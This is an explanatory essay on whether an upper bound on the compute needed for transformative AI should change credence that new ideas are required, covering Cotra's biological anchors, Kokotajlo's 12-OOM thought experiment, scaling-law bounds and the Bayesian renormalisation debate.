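# What an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI says about hypotheses that it needs new ideas

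## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people who have tried to forecast its arrival started from computation, reasoning that a developer needs a certain amount of it to build such a system and can afford only so much at any given time. Some arguments of this kind give only an upper bound, a particular, very large amount of computation that would be enough, though some smaller amount might be enough too.

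Suppose a person accepts an argument of this sort and now believes that a trillion times more computation than went into the leading AI systems of 2020 would be enough for transformative AI. She has to reassign whatever probability she had placed on higher requirements. Should she now think it more likely, less likely or just as likely as before that researchers will find a new idea that makes transformative AI possible on modest hardware?

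Each of these answers can seem plausible. She has ruled out the possibilities that need the most compute, so those that need less, including breakthroughs, seem to become more likely. But she has also learned that brute force would work, which removes one reason to think a breakthrough must come first. She might also doubt that a fact about brute force has any bearing on what ideas researchers will have.

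Forecasters measure computation, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, when a machine-learning system adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to fit data. It excludes the compute used to run the finished system. Large differences in compute are given in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Twelve OOMs above that is 10³⁵ FLOP.

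### The 2020 framework

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) shaped much of the later argument. In it, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, tried to estimate when some developer would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI. Her working definition, which she gave in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, was AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition doesn't specify how the system works. To get a quantity she could estimate, she asked how much compute it would take to train a single model that would bring about this change if many copies of it were at work throughout the economy.

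Her framework combines a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020 knowledge, a rate at which new ideas reduce that requirement, and a projection of the compute the best-funded developer can afford. The forecast date is when the falling requirement meets the rising budget.

Most of the work went into the distribution. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took quantities from biology that might be about the right size and called them anchors. The evolution anchor, for example, is an estimate of the compute needed to find human intelligence the way natural selection did. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra roughly estimated that our ancestors' populations performed about 10²⁵ FLOP in each of those seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

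Her neural-network anchors carry the most weight. They assume a model that runs on about ten times the computation of a human brain, and then work out how much training such a model would take:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. Her central figure for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, with a central figure of 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α is the number of learning episodes the model needs, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters (α is about 0.8). H is the "effective horizon", the length of one episode in subjective seconds. It is very short for a model that learns by predicting the next word, but may be very long for one that must learn to carry out year-long projects. H was her biggest source of uncertainty, and raising it from seconds to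 years raises the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one human's growing up, with an allowance for cruder methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
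| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement lies above every anchor | no estimate | 10% |

She told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and she thought people should remain very uncertain after reading her report.

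Cotra also reduced the probability at the low end of the distribution. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, roughly the amount used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. She therefore set the probability below that level to about zero, applied the same reasoning with decreasing force up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and scaled up the remaining probability. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon anchor about 10%, so she gave both less weight accordingly. An upper bound calls for a similar adjustment at the high end.

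She reserved the 10% at that other end for the possibility that all her estimates were too low. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used to produce them. Natural selection is also wasteful in ways that engineers could avoid. Populations grow as large as their niche will support, whether or not the search needs so many animals, and an animal's survival is a noisy signal of how clever it is. She could not estimate how far above the anchors the requirement would lie if they were all too low. To forecast dates, she assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

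Cotra gave two reasons why the requirement might exceed even her long-horizon estimate. Her numbers might be too small, for instance because the brain is more powerful than we think. Or present training techniques might be fundamentally limited, so that they always get stuck in one of astronomically many bad solutions. In that case more hardware would not help, and someone would have to find a new idea. A distribution over FLOP has no separate category for this case, so it is included at the top of the distribution as a very large compute requirement.

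The framework also represents new ideas as a rate of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she bases her rate on a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumes slower progress than that, partly because nobody can directly optimise the compute needed to train a transformative model before one exists. She distinguishes this steady improvement from "breakthrough" progress, which would take the task from impossible, or astronomically expensive, to broadly feasible.

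Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. A developer who buys ten times as much hardware and gets three times as much out of each operation has thirty times as much effective compute. With Ajeya Cotra's inputs, the forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed.

### Required compute depends on knowledge

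Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks this style of forecasting through an imaginary conversation, which opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected strong AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI had not arrived.

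Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three factors, of which Moravec understood one. The first is available compute, which can be graphed over time and extrapolated. The second is knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also grows over time but is much harder to measure. The third is the function that links them, which gives the compute required to build the system at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky writes that "we know almost nothing" about this function, but he is confident that people who really knew what they were doing could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

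The 2020 framework does include all three factors. Its distribution estimates the linking function at a single point, the knowledge of 2020, and its rate of algorithmic progress is a guess at how the function's value falls from there. The dispute is over whether anyone is in a position to make those estimates. Even if that dispute is unsettled, one can accept Yudkowsky's observation that "the compute required for transformative AI" is an incomplete phrase until someone adds "given what knowledge".

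"The compute needed for transformative AI" can mean two quantities. The fixed-knowledge requirement is the compute needed to train transformative AI using only the methods known at a stated date. Nobody is likely to observe it, because research will continue while budgets grow. First-system compute is the compute that the first transformative AI actually uses, with whatever ideas exist by then.

In an invented example, the fixed-knowledge requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP today and the largest affordable training run is 10²⁴ FLOP. Affordable compute grows by one OOM every two years, while new ideas cut the requirement by one OOM every three years. After twelve years, affordable compute has risen by six OOMs and the requirement has fallen by four, so both are 10³⁰ FLOP. The first transformative system therefore uses one ten-thousandth of the compute that today's methods would have needed.

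If a breakthrough in year four cuts the requirement to 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the amount the largest run can use by then, first-system compute drops to 10²⁶ FLOP. The fixed-knowledge requirement is still 10³⁴ FLOP, because later discoveries do not change what the old methods could have done. With the same breakthrough, the first system would also use 10²⁶ FLOP if the old methods would have needed 10⁵⁰ FLOP, or would have failed at any scale. An observer who knew only how much compute the first system used could not tell whether the old methods would have worked with enough compute or not at all.

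A compute bound is a claim that some stated amount of compute would be enough, which rules out higher requirements. The bound in the opening puzzle applies to the fixed-knowledge requirement as of 2020, while the breakthrough in the puzzle, which reduces the compute needed, concerns how the first system gets built. Much of the confusion comes from treating the two as the same. A person hears that high values are ruled out, moves their probability to low values, and counts "someone has a brilliant idea" among them. In a distribution like Cotra's, however, a low value means that the methods of 2020 would themselves have worked with little compute, and a brilliant idea in 2030 can't make that true.

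As long as researchers do not forget what they know, the compute requirement cannot rise, so an amount that would have been enough with the knowledge of 2020 will also be enough later, though a developer may use more than necessary. But if the first system needs very little compute, we can't infer how much the old methods would have needed, as the invented numbers show.

The puzzle's phrase "cheap breakthrough" also needs clarifying. A new-idea hypothesis is one on which transformative AI depends on an idea that nobody has yet found. This may be a needed idea, without which present methods fail at any affordable scale, or a shortcut idea, which makes transformative AI much cheaper to build, whether or not present methods would also achieve it. People who say they expect a breakthrough often do not specify which kind they mean. A bound on what present methods require is more relevant to needed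 ideas than to shortcut ideas.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in a claim regards it as about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of five. A conditional credence is the credence she gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true, and she gets it by division:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

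Let B be the claim that 10³⁵ FLOP would have been enough for transformative AI with the knowledge of 2020, and let A be the claim that a breakthrough that needs little compute produces the first transformative AI. Suppose her credence is 80% in B and 20% in A. Whether accepting B should change her credence in A also depends on her credence that both are true. If that is 16%, her credence in A given B is 16/80, or 20%, the same as before, so the two claims are independent. If it is 12%, accepting B should lower her credence in A to 15%. If it is 18%, accepting B should raise it to 22.5%. To choose between these cases, she needs a view about how ideas and compute are connected in the world.

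### The dispute of 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, raised the question publicly in 2021 with a thought experiment about what people could build with 12 orders of magnitude more compute and the ideas of 2020. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed his post as part of an attempt to bring something like academic peer review to the AI Alignment Forum, the website where it appeared. They and Kokotajlo argued partly about how to redistribute probability once very high compute requirements are ruled out, and whether hypotheses that transformative AI needs new ideas should get some of it.

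Doubts about scale have long shaped forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Cotra told Filan that, before her report, people tended to fall into two camps. One held that computers as powerful as the brain were already cheap, so advanced AI could come any day. The other held that deep learning could not get there, so it was perhaps 70 years off. She thought most people should spread their probability over the dates in between. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates had become the view of people who expect the current paradigm to fail. Their forecast depends almost entirely on the need for a new idea, so an argument that present methods would work at some scale counts against their reason for expecting a long wait.

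Forecasters still measure ideas in units of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data, and puts the reduction at several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. This convention is useful because it places hardware and ideas on one scale, but it can obscure whether a given probability of "not much compute" refers to existing methods that turn out to need little compute or to an idea that nobody has had yet.

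## What different upper bounds on compute rule out

Some amount of computation would surely be enough for transformative AI. A large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, and a long enough search would eventually find the right one. Daniel Kokotajlo concedes this, so he asks about a large but not too large amount, 10³⁵ FLOP.

People can accept the same upper bound, such as 10³⁵ FLOP, for different reasons. One person may believe that present methods would work with that much compute. Another may doubt that, but think that an automated search using that much compute would find what those methods lack. Both rule out higher compute requirements, but they disagree about whether transformative AI needs a new idea.

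### Present methods at vast scale

In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and AI research continues for five years. DeepMind spends 10³⁵ FLOP on its StarCraft player AlphaStar instead of 10²³, OpenAI does the same with GPT-3, and students get a trillion times more compute from their laptops. Kokotajlo asks what people could build, and how likely it is that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020. He intends the second answer as a probability that the fixed-knowledge requirement, as of 2020, is 10³⁵ FLOP or less.

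He imagines five projects.

| Project | What the researchers do | Where the compute goes |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized version of AlphaStar on the 30,000 games in the Steam store, then on predicting text, images and video | At most 10³⁰ FLOP for one game, about 10³⁴ for all of them |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters on the world's text, audio and video, then organise copies of it into a bureaucracy that splits up tasks | About 10³⁴ FLOP for training, and 10³⁵ to breed better bureaucracies over 50,000 generations |
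| Crystal Nights | Evolve creatures in a planet-sized virtual world | 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's estimate for natural selection |
| Skunkworks | Automate engineering by simulating designs, varying them and keeping the best | Simulations a million times more detailed, with 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a scanned brain, fill in the unknown details at random, and search for settings that let it learn | 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated year, for 10 billion simulated years |

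Kokotajlo puts the probability that transformative AI would appear at 90%. He would say 99% if he relied only on his own reasoning, because he could not describe a plausible world in which all five projects fail. Cotra's distribution has a median near 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies a probability of about 50%.

Kokotajlo's 90% is the probability that at least one project works, and the projects depend on different assumptions. OmegaStar and the training stage of Amp(GPT-7) use methods that existed in 2020 at a much larger scale. Crystal Nights uses the compute to search for an essential ingredient that some people suspect present neural networks lack. Neuromorph borrows a design from biology and searches for the details that neuroscience cannot supply. Skunkworks might not produce general intelligence, and Kokotajlo is unsure how much it would change the world.

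In a later note, he gave perhaps a 20% chance that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size, would break down within about six orders of magnitude. If they did, he thought Amp(GPT-7) had about an 80% chance of failing and OmegaStar would probably fail too, but he expected little effect on the other three. This implies about a 16% chance that Amp(GPT-7) fails for this reason, but it barely changes his overall answer. Someone could therefore agree with his 90% while having little confidence in scaled-up neural networks.

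The search projects are also open to doubt. One commenter applied Neuromorph to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly three dollars' worth of computing. Yet the commenter knew of no simulated worm as capable as a real one. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people are, and that he was not sure anyone had tried this kind of search. He thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five projects to succeed, but still gave it more than a 50% chance. Because the worm test is so cheap, the lack of a success counts somewhat against Neuromorph, but less than it would if several teams had tried and failed.

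During the five years, researchers with machines a trillion times faster would run experiments that nobody could run in the real 2016, and they might discover methods that nobody knew in the real 2020. Cotra likewise allows researchers two to five years to design the system. "Known methods would suffice" therefore has to mean that known methods plus a few years of development would suffice. Anyone who accepts the 10³⁵ bound because of OmegaStar or Amp(GPT-7) believes the claim in this sense.

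### Repeating natural selection

Cotra's evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, requires much less of the researchers. They would need some primitive nervous systems to start from, an environment that rewards intelligence, and a way to keep the most successful animals in each generation, but they would not need to know how intelligence works.

Most of the figure comes from nematodes. Cotra supposes that about 10²¹ of them are alive at any moment and that each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, which gives her 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's humans together perform nearly as much, but for almost all of evolutionary history there were no humans. Some sources give larger figures than the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's report. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives 10⁴³, which he quotes from memory, and Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵.

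She puts 10% on requirements above every anchor, which leaves about 90% on the evolution anchor's amount or less. She estimates that the whole AlphaStar training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so if training were as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She also points out that experts who are very pessimistic about machine learning could accept the evolution anchor, since they rarely consider training runs anywhere near that size.

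Anyone who accepts this bound believes that search can replace insight. If present networks lack some crucial mechanism, the search would find it, as natural selection did, and the researchers might not understand it even then. Accepting the bound does not require believing that any existing way of training a neural network would work. Cotra's number does not depend on literally re-running evolution, because a developer might also spend 10⁴¹ FLOP on an enormous but otherwise ordinary network. But the reason to think 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough is that evolution succeeded.

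The main criticism of the figure is that Cotra counts the operations inside nervous systems but not the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment. How much that adds depends on how detailed the environment must be. Giving it 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second would raise the total by less than half. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10¹² FLOP per second for every ten-metre square, about what a good graphics card provides. If instead each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own modest graphics card, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

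*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for a far larger correction. A child learns through computations in her brain, so it is reasonable to count only those. But natural selection improves DNA through whatever affects survival, including hearts, guts, predators and weather. On this view, there is no special reason to count only neurons, and a true upper bound would simulate everything at the level of molecules. The post estimates that this would take 10⁷⁰ FLOP, although the factors it lists (10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, one operation per atom per second, and 10¹⁶ seconds) multiply to 10⁶⁰. Either number is far more computation than any developer could run.

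The argument is a sound criticism of the claim that evolution *proves* 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough. It is weaker as an estimate of what a search would need, since engineers would have little reason to simulate every molecule in a gut. Cotra thinks that text, games or abstract mathematical environments, which take little compute to run, would probably be rich enough. If she is right, simulating the environment adds little to the total, but confidence that 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough then rests on a judgement about training environments rather than on the fact that evolution worked.

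In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt found it hard to build on Nuño Sempere's version of the environment objection, so they turned to energy instead. They converted the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. These results support Cotra's estimate of the computation that nervous systems performed. They don't answer the environment objection, because a computer has to perform a great many FLOP to simulate a river, even though the river itself performs none.

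Evolution may also have produced intelligence on Earth unusually quickly by luck. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how long it took. If most planets like ours need far more time, or never produce intelligence, then evolution's search usually takes more compute than our history suggests.

### The human lifetime

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds (about 32 years), only ten times as much as AlphaStar used. Competent adults are therefore evidence that some learning algorithm, given the right starting point, reaches human ability with about 10²⁴ FLOP.

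This figure is much lower than 10³⁵ or 10⁴¹, and as a claim about what is possible it is also much harder to dispute. The human lifetime shows that an algorithm this efficient exists, but nobody knows what it is, and finding the idea behind it could take five years or five hundred.

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is the stronger claim that researchers with 2020 knowledge could train a transformative model with about this much compute. Even assuming the hypothesis is true, her median, before her adjustment for low values, is a thousand times the brain's own figure. One reason is that artificial systems learn from far more experience than people do. By her estimates, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason is that human inventions tend to compare worse with nature in the resources needed to make them than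 in the resources needed to run them, and training is part of making a model.

A newborn may also start with a lot already in place, such as a feel for faces, objects and the structure of language. *Examining Evolution* contrasts the lifetime anchor, which assumes that ability comes mostly from the learning rule, with the evolution anchor, which assumes that most of the work lay in arriving at the structure a baby is born with. If the evolution anchor's assumption is right, 10²⁴ FLOP covers only the last part of a much larger computation, and researchers would still have to copy the starting structure, work it out for themselves, or search for it.

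Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the estimate for a human brain over a lifetime, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. Its methods were evidently much less efficient than the brain's. This doesn't refute the claim that some algorithm could produce transformative AI with a lifetime's worth of compute, because one algorithm's failure can't show that no better one exists.

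Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the brain is wasteful. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do in parallel much that a computer could do more efficiently in sequence. He also estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. But he denies that facts like these help with forecasting. He observes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations is no better, since AI systems and brains will use their operations very differently.

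### Extrapolating scaling laws

A bound can also come from measured trends in machine learning, without any appeal to biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose one that has become known as the Direct Approach. They start from language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and it follows a scaling law:

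loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. The amount by which the model's loss exceeds E is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge. If the excess is 0.001, an ideal judge needs about 1,800 tokens to become 90% sure. Human judges miss most clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown" factor.

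They then assume that indistinguishability implies competence. If an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, however long she studies them and whatever tools she uses, the model must be about as good at science as the people it imitates. The converse does not hold, since a program may play Go superbly without playing like a person. Imitation may therefore be a needlessly hard way to reach human ability, and the compute it takes is an upper bound on the compute needed.

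Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses a median slowdown of 53 in the formula and estimates that an average scientific paper runs to about 5,600 tokens. With its central scaling-law constants, a model would need roughly 10³¹ FLOP to pass as human for that length. Passing for ten times as long would take about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ FLOP in total. Epoch AI's staff, polled on how long the imitation must last to be transformative, gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute.

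Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing. To estimate what transformative AI will actually need, Epoch AI shifts the distribution down, because it expects a method that needs less compute than imitation to be found. It cuts the distance above 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so a bound of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes an estimate of about 10³². An early discussion, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, has a wider gap between bound and estimate, with a "hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵.

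The Direct Approach concerns known training methods, as OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) do, but it cannot show that those methods will keep working. It assumes they will keep improving and calculates how much they would have to be scaled up. This assumption is demanding, because a model can pass as human for the length of a paper only if its loss is within about 0.02 of E, and researchers know E only by fitting a curve to much smaller models. A small error in the fit could change the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough will reject the assumption, and the calculation gives her no reason to accept it.

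### Yudkowsky's doubt and what happened next

Yudkowsky did reject it. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky has an imaginary defender of Cotra's report suggest that her calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He expected that if the exact GPT architecture were scaled to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 methods, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not yet exist, so he was guessing how it would behave.

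If he was right, Cotra's short-, medium- and long-horizon figures were not bounds of any kind. Extra compute would have achieved almost nothing, and progress would have required a different design.

Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, agreed that the exact GPT architecture would probably not produce transformative AI, but he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender. He therefore reasoned that having enough compute for this brute-force method, and decades to invent improvements, set a soft upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption that Yudkowsky thought was probably false "tentative and probably true".

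Karnofsky's bound applies to dates as well as to compute. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that the framework treats transformative AI as the product of one vast run of trial and error, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be built that way. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy and attract money and data, while researchers keep improving how they design and train them. He reasons that by 2060 developers will be "swimming in compute" and will also have had 40 years to work on everything else. He gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

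This is a sensible way to argue about dates, but it weakens the bound as evidence about whether new ideas are needed. Forty years of research may include several breakthroughs. Someone can agree with Karnofsky about 2060 and still believe that the methods of 2020 would have failed at any scale, if they expect researchers to find better ones in time.

Models have not levelled off near GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance. Astral Codex Ten found in February 2026 that scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning. By then models were doing software tasks that take people hours, and were close to managing a full day's work. In November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, estimated that the longest tasks public models complete half the time take people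 up to 27 hours.

Yudkowsky's forecast was narrower than "AI will stall", however, and nobody has run the experiment he described, because developers changed their methods as they scaled up. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress at about a factor of three each year, and identifies one larger change around 2024, when models began to spend much more computation on reasoning before answering. It does not regard that change as the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. If it isn't, the record supports Karnofsky's view that something close to the GPT architecture would keep improving. A defender of Yudkowsky could still say that the methods of 2021 would have stalled without later ideas.

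No one has used anywhere near as much compute as these bounds specify. According to Forethought's figures, each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Reaching 10³⁵ FLOP from GPT-4 would take five more increases of that size. At the fourfold annual growth rate that Forethought quotes, developers would have completed little more than one of them by late 2026.

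## How ruling out high compute changes the probability of everything else

In the comments under Shimi, Collman and Perret's *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo argued with two of his reviewers about how someone who rules out requirements above 12 OOMs should redistribute the credence they had given them.

Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to have 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute soon. He inferred that if 12 OOMs would very probably be enough, then 6 OOMs, which developers could reach much earlier, are also more likely to be enough than he would otherwise have thought. Shimi asked why a plan for making something with a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made with a million. If the plan worked with a million dollars, he argued, its author should have given that as the price.

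### The bridge

Kokotajlo answered with the example of a bridge being built near his home town. You wonder how much steel it will take, but you know little about construction, so your guesses run from 10² to 10⁹ tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The local bridge will almost certainly need no more than that. Kokotajlo argued that you should spread the credence you had placed on larger amounts over all the remaining amounts, in proportion to what you believed before, rather than moving it all to just below the limit. You therefore also become more confident that the bridge needs only a few hundred or a few thousand tons.

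Suppose you gave a 12.5% probability to each of eight sizes, from hundreds of tons up to billions. The record rules out the top four, from millions upwards, so the other four double to 25% each. The probability you give to less than 10,000 tons rises from 25% to 50%, although you have learned nothing about small bridges in particular.

Renormalising means deleting what the evidence rules out and multiplying the probability of everything else by the same factor. *Understanding Conditionalization* (Meacham, 2015) similarly describes the standard Bayesian rule for learning as moving all your credence onto the evidence while keeping the ratios between the possibilities that entail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an intuitive reason for keeping the ratios. If the evidence is true in two possibilities, it cannot by itself favour either, so a person who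 was twice as confident in one as in the other should remain so.

### Approach X and approach Y

Collman objected that a person often has reasons for a particular credence, and that renormalising ignores them. Suppose a forecaster gives some approach X a 20% chance of working. If it works, transformative AI will take at most 5 OOMs. If it doesn't, she thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that 5 OOMs will be enough. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that it will take 13 OOMs or more. Then she learns that a different approach, Y, has a 95% chance of working, and that if it works, transformative AI will take at most 12 OOMs.

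Her starting credence in 5 OOMs or fewer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or 20.08%. If she deletes the whole 30% at the top, the remaining credences add up to 70%, and she has to divide each of them by 0.7:

20.08% / 0.7 = 28.7%

Collman put the naive result at about 26%, which is what you get by giving the low range a fifth of the freed 30 points, or 6 points. But giving every range a share in this way would leave 9 of the 30 points unassigned, so full renormalising gives 28.7%. Approach Y might also fail, but even if the whole 5% chance of that stays on 13 OOMs or more, renormalising gives 27.3%.

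Collman's objection applies to all of these figures. The news about Y has no bearing on whether X works, so he thought her credence in 5 OOMs or fewer should stay at almost exactly 20%. Nearly all of the freed probability should go to the range from 6 to 12 OOMs.

Kokotajlo replied that he did not see why. He said that for a Bayesian, ruling out alternatives to a hypothesis is evidence for it, and a requirement of 13 or more orders of magnitude is an alternative to X.

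### Two coins

Collman then offered a simpler case, a game with two fair coins, x and y. You score 1 if x lands heads, 2 if x lands tails and y lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. Before you look, your credences in the three scores are 50%, 25% and 25%.

You look at y and see heads, so you can't have scored 3. You score 1 exactly when x lands heads, and y has no influence on x, so the probability of a score of 1 stays at 50%. The whole 25% from a score of 3 goes to a score of 2, which rises to 50%. Renormalising over the two remaining scores would wrongly give 50/75, or 66.7%, for a score of 1 and 33.3% for a score of 2.

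Kokotajlo replied that this is still renormalising, because a score of 1 covers two more specific hypotheses and seeing heads on y rules out one of them.

| Coin x | Coin y | Score | Credence before | Credence after seeing heads on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Tails | Tails | 3 | 25% | 0% |

A score of 1 loses half its credence, and renormalising then doubles the remaining half. Collman agreed that everyone renormalises at the end, but he objected to doing this over the coarse hypotheses, which is correct only if the evidence affects all the surviving hypotheses evenly.

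Renormalising over the scores themselves can also be right. Suppose you never see the coins, but you ask a referee who knows your score whether you scored 3, and he truthfully says no. This rules out only the last row of the table. The other three rows now each have a probability of one third, so your credence in a score of 1 rises to 66.7%. Seeing heads on y also rules out a score of 3, but it rules out the second row too.

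The same thing can happen when Collman's forecaster hears about Y. If someone who knew the answer told her only that the requirement is below 13 OOMs, her credence in X should rise, as Kokotajlo said. But if she learns that Y works, and Y's success is independent of X's, her credence in X should not change.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when people can safely renormalise over coarse hypotheses. One of their examples has three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names *b*. If *a* renormalises after ruling out *b*'s survival, his chance of dying falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would have fallen by the same amount if the jailer had named *c*, so *a* could have made the same update without asking.

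His mistake is to leave out how the jailer chooses a name. If c is going to survive, the jailer has to name b. If a is going to survive, the jailer can name either b or c, and we assume he picks at random. He is therefore half as likely to name b if a survives as if c survives, so a's chance of surviving stays at 1/3 and c's rises to 2/3. As in the coin game, one of the remaining hypotheses gets all of the probability that the eliminated one had.

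Renormalising over the coarse hypotheses works only if the person was equally likely to receive this evidence under each remaining hypothesis. The bridge example roughly satisfies this condition, since the length of the world's longest bridge hardly depends on whether a distant town needs 300 tons of steel or 300,000. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is certain to hold only when the possible pieces of evidence never overlap, and that it rarely holds otherwise. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes these puzzles to using a set of possibilities too simple to represent how the evidence reached the person, not to conditioning itself.

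### The rule

Let H be a hypothesis and e the evidence. Kokotajlo pictured the credence in H as divided between two buckets, one for H with e true and one for H with e false. Learning e empties the second bucket. The first contains P(H) × P(e given H), and dividing by P(e) makes the surviving credences add up to 100% again:

P(H given e) = P(H) × P(e given H) / P(e)

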